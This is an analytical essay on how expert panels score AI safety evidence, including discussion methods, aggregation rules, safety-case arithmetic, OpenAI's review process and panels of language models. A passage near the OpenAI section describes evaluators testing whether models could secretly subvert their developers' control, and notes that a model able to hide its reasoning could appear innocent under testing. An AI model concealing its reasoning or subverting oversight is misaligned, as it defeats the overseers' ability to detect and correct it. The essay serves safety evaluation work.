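Fraser and colleagues compare the groups' 84 per cent accuracy with the 61 to 86 per cent in earlier studies that used surveys and prediction markets, where people trade bets on the outcome. The comparison can't show which method is better because the studies used different sets of claims. The 86 per cent came from a survey and a market without structured discussion.

#### A harder test with new claims

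Remembered answers were much less of a problem in a later study. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions about early pandemic research against 29 new replications. Most of the 98 experienced participants had finished at least one degree, and they knew something about research methods. The 88 beginners were undergraduates. Both sets of participants worked in small groups using the IDEA protocol.

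| Measure | Experienced, before | Experienced, after | Beginners, before | Beginners, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the distance from the truth, individuals | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| On the right side of one half, individuals | 64.2% | 61.3% | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| On the right side of one half, groups | 69% | 64% | 59% | 66% |

The first row best shows whether people learned anything, because convergence can't affect it. The experienced participants gained almost nothing from discussion, and the beginners gained 1.4 percentage points. Part of that small gain may come from greater optimism. The beginners' average prediction rose from 66.8 to 69.1 per cent, and 19 of the 29 claims replicated. Anyone who raised every probability by 2.3 points would have gained 2.3 × (19 − 10)/29, or 0.7 of a point, without getting better at telling which claims would replicate.

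The changes in the last row look larger, but they are based on only 116 group judgements. If each type of group made half of these, a five-point fall means that about three judgements ended up on the wrong side of 50%.

Somebody who predicted success every time would have been right on 66 per cent of the claims, about as often as these groups were after reading and discussion. A separate team ran a prediction market and surveys on the same claims. The market's final prices predicted the correct outcome for 69 per cent of them, and the average survey answers did so for 72 per cent. The market's opening prices, which depended only on the statistical significance of the original results, were more accurate than either, at 76 per cent. A safety panel should include a simple formula of this kind in its own tests, to check that discussion adds accuracy beyond what the formula provides.

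#### Larger and older records

SCORE, the much larger research programme for which repliCATS made most of its predictions, released results in April 2026. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives prediction success rates of 76 per cent for repliCATS and 78 per cent for a rival project that used surveys and prediction markets, each by its best-performing measure. Of the 164 papers tested in the programme, 49 per cent replicated, so predicting that every paper would replicate would have done much worse than either project. Discussion and betting therefore seem to work about equally well, although market participants also learn from one another by watching the prices.

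Researchers could find out how much of the 76 per cent came from discussion. The dataset described in *repliCATS-SCORE* contains each participant's judgements from both rounds for 4,000 claims. For the claims that somebody has tried to replicate, an analyst could repeat the calculation above and check whether the three-point gain appears again.

Older evidence also suggests, on balance, that discussion improves accuracy. In the US intelligence tournament mentioned earlier, most people who used the IDEA protocol became more accurate and better calibrated after discussion. Those results also compare the same people before and after discussion. Research on the Delphi method generally finds that accuracy improves over the rounds, but in some studies the experts' answers converged without getting closer to the truth. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares the main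 protocols with one another, so the evidence can't show which kind of discussion works best.

### When does talking help?

Discussion makes scores more accurate when panel members move towards whoever is more accurate, and less accurate when they move towards someone who is more persuasive for some other reason. A simple model shows how much more accurate than the others the persuasive person has to be for discussion to help.

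Suppose five experts make independent errors. After the discussion, the first expert's score stays the same and the other four move halfway towards it. In the panel's new average, the first expert has a weight of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1. If the first expert's errors have variance *v* and everyone else's have variance *s*², the variance of the average changes like this:

| | Variance of the average |
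|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.04*v* + 0.16*s*² |
| After the discussion | 0.36*v* + 0.04*s*² |

If the first expert is no better than the others, *v* equals *s*² and the variance doubles from 0.2*s*² to 0.4*s*². The panel's average is then as accurate as the average of two and a half independent experts. Discussion improves the average only if *v* is less than 0.375*s*², meaning the first expert's typical error is less than about 61 per cent of the others'.

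An expert who has seen an important fact the others missed can easily meet that condition. In the invented panel, moving towards Expert E made sense because E was right about the logs, whatever E's general ability. Someone whose only advantage is seniority or a confident manner would rarely meet that condition.

This may explain why the replication studies had different results. Psychologists discussing psychology papers could tell one another which methods had a poor reputation or which effects looked too large. In the pandemic study, neither the beginners nor the experienced participants had expertise in all the subjects, so they had less knowledge to share. But the two studies also differed in their participants, their claims, and how likely people were to remember the answers, so this is only a plausible explanation.

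The same condition helps explain two results that showed little or no gain. The Zurich students saw one another's estimates but not the reasons for them, so they couldn't tell who knew something. The cybercrime experts exchanged reasons, but they disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real malware work, and nobody in either group had a fact that could settle it. More discussion of a question like that is unlikely to make the scores more accurate, so the facilitator should record the question for the report and move on.

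The quality of people's reasoning may matter as well. In the experiment with 25 claims, participants who gave a wider variety of reasons made more accurate predictions. This doesn't prove that asking for more reasons would help, because accurate people may just have had more to say. But a facilitator could try it with little effort, for example by asking each expert for one reason to raise the score and one to lower it.

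### How groups go wrong

Groupthink can begin when one person keeps a doubt private. Suppose Expert E had joined a meeting without scoring first and heard A, B and C praise the tests. E might wonder whether the refusals had an innocent explanation, and keep quiet. D, who had a smaller doubt about the tools, would then hear three people in favour and nobody against, and might keep quiet too. Each person who keeps quiet makes the agreement look stronger to the next. The pressure to agree grows if the chair has already expressed a view, or if the developer is waiting for the result before a release.

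The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in the 1970s. He studied American foreign-policy decisions, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, and argued that close-knit groups of advisers suppress doubts to protect their unity. Case studies are a weak test of that claim. The analyst already knows which decisions went badly, and could probably search the records of almost any group and find somebody who kept quiet. Case studies also can't show how often close-knit groups make good decisions. Janis's account is therefore more useful as a list of warning signs than as a tested theory, and a facilitator shouldn't assume that a friendly panel will judge badly.

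Group polarization is a different problem, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. If four of five experts are worried about a model, most of the arguments they hear will be reasons to worry, including some they hadn't thought of themselves. Members may also want to appear at least as concerned as their colleagues. A panel that started with an average risk estimate of 20 per cent could end at 30 per cent without any new evidence about the model.

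More extreme scores are sometimes correct, though. Two experts who each reach 0.80 from different evidence should arrive at 0.94 when they combine it (see the section on averaging). The facilitator can compare the reasons experts wrote in each round. If the second-round reasons include facts that most experts hadn't mentioned in the first, the experts probably had good grounds to move. If they repeat the same points in stronger words, the report should give the first-round average beside the final one.

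The cybercrime workshop provides little evidence of polarization. Group A's average rose from about 52 to 58 per cent on the fourth task, further from the 25 per cent baseline, but it fell slightly on each of the first three tasks and rose by less than two points on the fifth.

### Remedies and how far to trust them

**Private revision** lets experts keep their original scores without having to disagree in public, for example with a senior colleague. In the experiment with 25 claims, people left 40 per cent of their judgements unchanged, which suggests that many felt free to do so. Private revision can't protect against a bad argument that has persuaded everyone, and it didn't prevent near-complete agreement within the two cybercrime groups.

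**Having the leader speak last** follows from the model above. If four people move halfway towards the first speaker's score, the choice of first speaker matters a good deal. The facilitator can ask the most junior member to begin and the chair to wait until everyone else has explained their score. This is easy to do, but there is little direct evidence about how well it works. Hanea and colleagues know of no study of how facilitators affect group dynamics in these protocols.

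**Anonymous reasons** let experts judge an argument without knowing who made it. The repliCATS platform showed each group's first estimates and reasons anonymously before discussion started. But anonymity sometimes hides useful information about the writer. If a reason depends on years of laboratory experience, the other experts should know that the writer has it. The facilitator can add a short description, such as "has run this type of experiment", if it would not identify the person.

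**An assigned critic** is told to argue against the majority. This guarantees that somebody will question the first plausible answer, which is useful when all the experts agree from the start. But everyone knows the critic is playing a part, so they can dismiss the objections without much thought. The critic may also miss the real fault. In the invented panel, a critic of the test report might have complained about the number of tools and never opened the logs.

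A real dissenter usually has a specific reason for disagreeing and will keep defending it when the others respond. If the panel has one, the facilitator should give that person enough time and should not appoint a critic as well. Organisers are more likely to have a dissenter if they recruit people known to disagree about the subject. If nobody dissents, an appointed critic should have a concrete task, such as reading 50 randomly chosen test logs and reporting anything that could change a score.

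Using two separate panels is the most informative safeguard and the most expensive. Each panel discusses the same evidence, using the same rubric, and has no contact with the other until both have submitted final scores. If their scores are similar, the result probably doesn't depend on who happened to speak first. The panels can still share a bias, especially if all the members read the same misleading summary.

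An organiser with ten experts could split them into two panels of five instead of using one panel of ten. Hanea and colleagues say the usual advice is four to ten experts per panel, and warn that groups smaller than five are sensitive to outliers. Murray and colleagues add that groups larger than five tend not to use everyone's opinion fully. If the organiser needs a single figure, they can still take the plain average of all ten final scores.

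The two panels' averages will differ a little by chance, and the spread of the private first scores can be used to estimate how much. Suppose the first scores on an item typically have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The standard error is then 0.7/√5, or 0.31, for each panel's average and 0.31 × √2, or 0.44, for the gap between them. A gap of more than about 0.9 points would be unusual. Using the second scores would underestimate the gap expected by chance, because discussion has already brought them closer together. On the last cybercrime task, Group B's final estimates were identical, which would make almost any gap look significant.

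If the gap is large, the facilitators can give each panel the other's written reasons and ask everyone to score the item again in private. A panel that had overlooked a fact should move towards the other. If neither moves, the report can give both averages and explain the disagreement. In the workshop, the disagreement was about whether a model that can solve hacking puzzles can also help with the messier work of developing real malware.

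## How do scores on single items become a verdict on the model?

After its second round, the invented panel gave a mean of 0.8 to the item "the tests drew out the model's full ability". Someone then has to combine this score with those for the rubric's other items into one verdict. Averaging reduces individual errors when several experts score the same item, but different items cover different things, so a gap between their scores need not be an error. If the tests deserve a 0 and the safeguards a 4, an average of 2 describes neither of them.

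### Four rules for one score sheet

Here is an invented score sheet for two models, P and Q.

| Item | Weight | Pass mark | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | 30% | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| The tests covered the important tasks | 20% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The testers attacked the safeguards thoroughly | 30% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The developer could withdraw the model quickly | 10% | 1 | 4 | 2 |
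| Outsiders could check the results | 10% | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The verdict depends on which rule the organisers chose.

| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| The average must be at least 2.5 | 3.2, passes | 2.2, fails |
| The weighted sum must be at least 2.5 | 2.8, passes | 2.4, fails |
| The weakest item must be at least 2 | 0, fails | 1, fails |
| Every item must reach its own pass mark | Fails on the first item | Passes |

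P's tests don't show what it can do, but it still passes on the average because it has an excellent score of 4 on each of the other four items. Giving the first item more weight changes this only if the weight is large. With a weight of *w* on the first item, P's weighted sum is 4(1 − *w*), which falls below 2.5 only if *w* is more than 37.5 per cent. At most two items can have that much weight, so if a rubric has three possible fatal gaps, weights can't guard against all of them.

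The weakest-item rule correctly fails P, but it also fails Q because outsiders could not check the results, which treats that flaw as being as serious as worthless tests. Separate pass marks let the organisers demand more on some items than on others. This method ignores how far a model exceeds each mark, which is a drawback only if somebody also wants a ranking. The Future of Life Institute's index averages grades across six domains, so a company can offset a poor grade for existential safety with good ones elsewhere. That is tolerable when comparing companies, but much less so when deciding whether to release a model.

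Each extra pass mark adds another chance of failing a sound model by accident. Suppose every item deserves a 3, every pass mark is 2.5, and the panel's average for an item has a standard error of 0.31, as in the example of two panels. Each item then has about a 5 per cent chance of falling short. The chance that at least one item falls short is about 25 per cent with five items and over 95 per cent with 60. Organisers should keep pass marks for the few items serious enough to fail the model on their own, and have the panel look again at any item that fails narrowly.

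Applying a pass mark to an average can also hide a fatal gap. In the first round, the invented panel's mean for the first item was 2.4, which clears a pass mark of 2, even though Expert E had already reported the fault that later changed A's and B's minds. If even one expert scores such an item 0, the facilitator should check the reason before any calculation.

A strong score can sometimes make up for a weak one. Barrett and colleagues distinguish an inability argument, in which the model can't do the harm, from a control argument, in which it could but the developer's controls prevent it. Either would be enough if it were sound, so a developer that has shown its safeguards are reliable may not need to show that the model is incapable. The panel should therefore look at the stronger argument. When the verdict needs every item, the panel should look at the weakest. The rubric has to record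 which items are alternatives and which are all necessary, and a safety case does this by setting out how each claim depends on the others.

### Seven components at 99.3 per cent

Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, to work out how confidence in small claims adds up to confidence in a large one. Their example is a hypothetical fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three smaller claims support it:

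- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day
- the company revises its safety case within five days of that
- it takes the model offline within one more day

Each small claim has evidence and a side-claim about why that evidence is good enough. For the last claim, the evidence is a successful rehearsal of the shutdown, and the side-claim is that the rehearsal resembled a real emergency. A fourth side-claim, that the three steps follow one another without delay, connects them. This makes seven components: three judgements of how well the evidence supports a claim, and four side-claims.

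If the components are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities. With each at 99.3 per cent, it is

0.993⁷ = 0.952

Alternatively, the analyst can add up the doubts and subtract them from 1. Each component has a doubt of 0.007, which gives

1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

To be 95 per cent confident in this fragment, a developer would therefore need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in every part of it, and the fragment is only a small piece of a full safety case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would switch off a profitable model. With lower illustrative figures, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three pieces of evidence, the product was 0.2. The summed doubts came to more than 1, so the second method gave a confidence of zero.

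#### What independence changes

Barrett and colleagues describe both calculations as assuming independence, but only multiplying the probabilities requires it. Subtracting every component's doubt from 100 per cent gives a minimum however the components are related, and that minimum is exact when no two of them can fail together. The maximum is the weakest component's probability, reached when the others fail only if that one does too. The true figure is therefore between 95.1 and 99.3 per cent for seven components at 99.3 per cent, and between 30 and 90 per cent for seven at 90 per cent.

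Barrett and colleagues point out that in this fragment the same budget and staff may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If one budget cut would ruin all three, their failures overlap, and multiplying their probabilities gives too pessimistic a result. The calculation also treats every component as necessary, but the company could still meet the seven-day limit if one of the small claims failed, for example if detection took two days and revision only three.

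#### How the pooling rule carries through

The invented panel's five members gave one claim probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. The arithmetic mean of these is 0.81, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.895. If all seven components of the argument had these figures, multiplying them would give the whole argument a probability of 0.23 (0.81⁷) with the arithmetic mean and about twice that, 0.46 (0.895⁷), with the geometric mean of odds.

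The order of the calculation matters just as much. The analyst can pool the experts' answers for each component and then multiply, or multiply each expert's seven answers first and then pool the products. If each expert repeated one answer across all seven components, the experts' products would be 0.93, 0.70, 0.48, 0.21 and 0.002.

| Rule | Pool each component, then multiply | Multiply each expert's answers, then pool |
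|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The ranking of the two rules has reversed. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first amounts to picking an expert at random for each component, so E's doubts lower the result seven separate times. Multiplying first amounts to picking one expert and using that person's scores for every component. The ransomware study described earlier multiplied first, which seems the better choice when an expert who is pessimistic about one component is pessimistic about the rest for the same reason. Pooling first makes more sense if E's doubts about one component are unrelated to the others. An analyst who reports only one of these four figures makes a large decision for the reader.

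#### Separate lines of evidence

Adding a necessary claim to a chain lowers the combined probability, while adding a second, separate argument for a claim already in the chain raises it. Suppose each of the seven components at 0.81 had another independent argument of the same strength, and either argument would be enough. Both would fail with a probability of 0.19², or 0.036, so each component would have a probability of 0.964, and the product of all seven would rise from 0.23 to 0.77.

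The gain depends on the two arguments having different weaknesses. If half the doubt about each comes from a fault that would spoil both, such as counting refusals as failures, a pair gives only about 0.895 and the seven together give 0.46. Shared faults therefore make a chain of claims safer than the product suggests, but a backup argument less useful than it looks.

Barrett and colleagues give a formula for what a second piece of evidence adds. If *C* is the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two results, then

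P(*C* | *E*₁, *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C*, *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second result raises confidence in the claim. The right side is large when the second result would be surprising given only the first, but unsurprising if the claim were also true.

For example, an expert might give a claim a probability of 0.80 after one reassuring test. A different team then runs another kind of test, which would give a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. The overall chance of a reassuring result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78, so such a result raises the expert's confidence to 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.78, or 0.92. If the second test repeated the first one's method, it might give a reassuring result 85 per cent of the time even if the claim were false, and the expert's confidence would rise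 only to 0.81. A panel should therefore not count six tests of the same kind as six independent pieces of evidence.

### Looking for reasons the case could fail

A defeater is a specific reason why part of a safety case may fail. Barrett and colleagues describe three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as another laboratory getting the model to do what the developer said it couldn't. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as Expert E's objection to the logs. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. One example is the objection from cybercrime experts that skill at hacking puzzles reveals little about real malware work.

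In Assurance 2.0, until the team resolves a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe. A high probability elsewhere in the case does not change this. If the defeater turns out to be right, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Small doubts may remain, but the developer must assess the risk from each and accept it openly.

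"Unsupported" is a useful verdict for a panel. Expert E's discovery removed a reason for thinking the model was safe but didn't prove it dangerous. A panel that could only choose "safe" or "unsafe" would have to misstate that.

#### Why outsiders should look

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and Barrett and colleagues worry that this will lead them, for instance, to choose test tasks that are unlikely to draw out a dangerous ability. They propose appointing challengers who have the opposite aim. The team first searches its own argument for flaws, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on the case then do the same, followed by people from outside the company, and the team revises the case after each search. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are both biased but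 their arguments can still lead to a fair verdict. They also cite a missile defence system in which an outside review found a risk of accidental launch. One of the people who challenged that safety case attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

The comparison with a trial is a little optimistic, because a prosecutor can compel witnesses and see the documents, while outside evaluators of AI models have mostly had much less access. An outsider with three days and no logs is unlikely to match a team that has spent months on its argument.

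#### Which doubts to resolve first

All the defeaters need an answer eventually, but the order in which they are addressed affects how soon a bad case is discovered. Barrett and colleagues suggest considering how likely each defeater is to be right, how much work checking it would take, how much it would lower confidence in the top claim, and whether it would break the logic of the argument. They advise starting with defeaters that are likely to be right and easy to check.

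Suppose one doubt has an 80 per cent chance of being right and takes a day to check, while another has a 20 per cent chance and takes ten days. A team that stops as soon as it finds a real fault would spend an average of 3 days (1 + 0.2 × 10) if it started with the first doubt, and 10.8 days (10 + 0.8 × 1) if it started with the second. Opening the logs to check for refusals is the first kind of job, and rerunning all the tests with better tools is the second. If the model is already in use, finding the fault sooner also means people are exposed to it for less time.

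### Who judges a case at OpenAI?

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.) OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and is still writing a framework for them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. A case that satisfied them would therefore justify a training run but not a release.

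The guidelines do specify who judges. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk in a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its contents.

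How the reviewers should reach their judgement is much less clear. The procedure that 卜 describes has no rubric, no private first scores, no probabilities and no rule for combining opinions. It resembles the search for defeaters more than a scoring panel, although the person who writes the dissent works for the same company.

Letting any one reviewer veto a run makes sense if missing a fatal flaw is much worse than delaying a sound run. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sound run.

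| Rule | Stops a run with a fatal flaw | Stops a sound run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 94% | 27% |
| Two of the three must object | 65% | 3% |

The 94 per cent figure depends heavily on the executives judging independently. Three executives of one company who read the same case and the same dissent may all miss the same flaw. If they always missed the same flaws, giving all three a veto would stop no more bad runs than giving one of them a veto.

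OpenAI has since added outsiders. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months to ask whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

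- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control
- strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

Averaging the scores for these four claims would work badly. The first three are partly separate lines of evidence that the models are not subversive. But if the fourth claim failed, high scores on the second and third would offer little reassurance, because a model that could hide its reasoning might also look innocent in tests and in daily use.

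### Should the verdict have a number?

Many people who work with safety cases would rather not put a probability on them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Some doubted that a single figure could represent the mixed evidence behind a claim. In an earlier review, Graydon and Holloway found that supporters of these methods usually illustrate them with examples rather than testing them in experiments or against past cases. Some of the methods also gave implausible results.

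Multiplying scores can also penalise careful work. Suppose an expert gives a claim 0.95. A more careful team splits the same claim into five parts, and the expert gives each part 0.97, which feels at least as confident, but the product is about 0.86. Each part would need 0.99 to keep the product at about 0.95, and few people can reliably tell 0.97 from 0.99. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the result upwards for a more thorough argument, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such adjustments are subjective.

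Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids some of these problems because analysts apply it only after checking the logic, and because it tends to give cautious results. They concede that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help. Rough numbers are enough for this. When components are multiplied together, raising one from 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies the result by 1.17, while raising one from 0.9 to 1 multiplies it by only 1.11, so effort is better spent on the weaker component.

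Another reply is to change the claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" is too strong for anyone to be very confident in it. A developer could instead claim that the probability of harm above a stated number of deaths or dollars is at most a stated percentage, and argue for that figure in the case. The decision-maker can then compare the claim with a limit set in advance, though somebody still has to judge whether the argument supports the figure.

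The objections seem strong enough that a product of 0.951 against a threshold of 0.95 should not by itself justify releasing a model. They are a weaker reason to drop the numbers altogether, since multiplying them corrects people's tendency to be overconfident about long chains of claims. The report could give the minimum and maximum as well as the product, so that nobody mistakes the result for a measurement.

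### What the decision-maker should receive

The person who decides will often read one page. For the invented panel, it could look like this.

| Entry | What the panel reports |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The evidence does not support the claim that the model can't seriously help a novice. The panel has not found the claim to be false. |
| Deciding item | "The tests drew out the model's full ability", with a pass mark of 2 |
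| First scores | 4, 3, 3, 2, 0 (mean 2.4) |
| Second scores | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 (mean 0.8) |
| Why they moved | The logs showed that the testers had counted 30 refusals as failures. |
| Remaining dissent | Two experts would pass the item because they think the 70 attempted tasks are informative. Three would not, and one of them suspects that the model refused the most dangerous tasks. |
| What would change the verdict | Running the 30 refused tasks on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If it completes fewer than ten, its total stays below the limit of 50 that the developer set before testing. |

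If only the second scores appeared, a reader might assume that everyone had noticed the fault at once. The dissent matters because a decision-maker who finds the reason for a pass persuasive should know that two experts who read the logs would have passed the item for that reason. The last row gives the developer something to do, and because the panel has named the result in advance, it will be harder to reinterpret afterwards.

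Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text where possible, since executives may have little technical background. A row of five dots for each item, with a line at the pass mark, would be enough. A chart that colours each item green or red according to its average would hide the disagreements the panel worked to uncover.

The page also needs an expiry condition for the verdict. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context", so a verdict on a model with no internet access doesn't apply once the developer connects it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They also suggest giving the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

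Redaction can remove the reasons a dissenter relied on. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI offer one way to deal with this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects those conclusions. Before it starts work, a panel could ask for the same right to explain the effect of redactions, and let any member who still disagrees write that explanation for their own dissent.

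## Can language models sit on the panel?

A developer may replace a model before a human panel finishes assessing it. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* finished their three rounds in late 2025, and the paper came out in June 2026. Experts' estimates can also be out of date when they are made. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* includes a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters conducted before Claude Mythos was released, so their answers could not account for that model.

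Language models are much faster than human experts. The ransomware study described earlier took weeks or months of nine experts' time. Researchers later had GPT-5.1 play five experts and answer the same questions, which took under 11 minutes and cost about $11. At that price, a panel of language models could score the evidence again whenever a developer changed the model being assessed.

### An early trial with 50 copies of one model

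In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as panellists for safety cases. They ran 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now long-outdated OpenAI model, and told each to answer as one of 40 kinds of expert, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. Every instance gave a probability in each round, and the next round's prompt included a summary of the answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

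They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. All the questions appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended that October, so it couldn't have read the answers. On this set, the panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than the human forecasters'. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its answers varied more, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

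Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each of the 100 a 35 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. The panel had a similar difficulty distinguishing between eight defeaters, the specific reasons why a cyber safety case might fail. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent, which is little help to a team deciding which to investigate first.

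Ten repeat runs for each defeater typically varied by only four to seven points. Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, because human experts' assessments can vary a great deal. But repeating the procedure only shows that its answer is stable, so it would not reveal an error that the model learned in training and repeated in every run.

The final average had the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues weighted each instance in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its answers across rounds. Suppose one expert answers 70, 71 and 70 per cent over three rounds, while another starts at 70, learns an important fact, and answers 30 in both later rounds. The second expert's standard deviation is 40 times the first's, so the first expert gets 40 times the weight. On the invented panel, Experts A and B would have lost influence because they changed their scores after learning about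 the refusals.

### How Scalable Delphi works

Scalable Delphi, a method from 2026, copies the human procedure more closely. A language model simulates five experts, who each receive a written evidence package and give an estimate with reasons. For questions about hacking, the experts include a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The model also acts as a mediator, which receives the anonymous answers and summarises where they agree and disagree, but doesn't recommend a figure. Each expert then confirms or revises its estimate and explains why. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both now have successors.

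The researchers first tested the panel on questions with known answers, hiding one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asking the panel to predict it from other agents' scores and descriptions. Across three benchmarks (BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym), the two models' predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. On Cybench, the average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. Memory doesn't seem to explain this accuracy, because the errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points when the models had to recall the scores without any evidence.

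The researchers also removed parts of the evidence to see whether the panel was using it. With only anonymous numbers, one simulated expert estimated the missing agent's score at 32.5 per cent because that fitted the steps between the other scores. With names and descriptions, the same expert compared the agent with stronger and weaker models and chose about 30 per cent. Across the tests, estimates became more accurate as the researchers supplied more evidence. A safety panel could run a similar check by withholding the test logs from a model. If the model gives the tests the same score without the logs, it probably isn't using them.

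Predicting a benchmark score is still much easier than judging a risk. The score exists, and the other agents' scores narrow it down. For risk, nobody can give the panel a list of similar models with the number of attacks each one caused. A panel could predict every score on Cybench and still be wrong about what those scores mean for crime, the question that divided the two human groups in the malware workshop. The researchers say a reliable estimator must predict benchmark scores accurately, but accept that this accuracy can't prove the risk estimates right.

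### Comparisons with human panels

The researchers then reran three human studies with language models. On the malware workshop's tasks, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from Group A's, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. GPT-5.1 therefore agreed closely with only one side of an unsettled dispute between experts. Opus 4.1's estimates were higher and differed from Group A's by 12.8 points.

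In the ransomware study, both models gave probabilities close to the human medians, but their estimates of quantities differed much more from the human ones. The table gives the second-round medians for an AI able to solve the hardest task. Its last row is the product of the two rows above.

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
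| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's total is about 19 times GPT-5.1's. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, because both include the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

Murray and colleagues, who ran the original ransomware study, had found a difference in the other direction with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five experts it simulated gave probabilities within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but quantities up to 70 per cent lower. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

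Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes estimated a smaller effect for an AI that could solve a harder task, although Murray and colleagues explained in the prompt that such an AI could solve all the easier ones too. They suggest that the model may have given more weight to each task's relevance, or ranked the tasks by difficulty better than they had. They used the model for the thousands of estimates that their human panel had no time to make, and one cybersecurity expert checked all the results for implausible values.

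The third study that Scalable Delphi reran was about ice sheets and sea-level rise. For 2050 with strong warming, both models estimated a rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study dates from 2019, so the models may have been trained on text about it.

The ice-sheet study also shows an advantage of a simulated panel, which can revisit a question without remembering its earlier answers. Human experts remember theirs and may anchor on them. When the researchers added observations from after 2018 and ran GPT-5.1 again, its medians fell by 11 to 28 per cent.

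### The ambiguous ransom question

In one case, the models' reasoning did explain why their estimates differed from the humans'. In the ransomware study, the human and simulated experts estimated the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to the information sheet, 30 per cent of victims pay, and those who pay give an average of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. On each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, an average that includes victims who pay nothing.

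GPT-5.1's written reasons included this multiplication. Opus 4.1's did not, and the researchers found it only in the reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. When they reworded the question to ask how much victims pay when they do pay, every simulated expert's estimate for the easiest task was within 6 per cent of $550,000.

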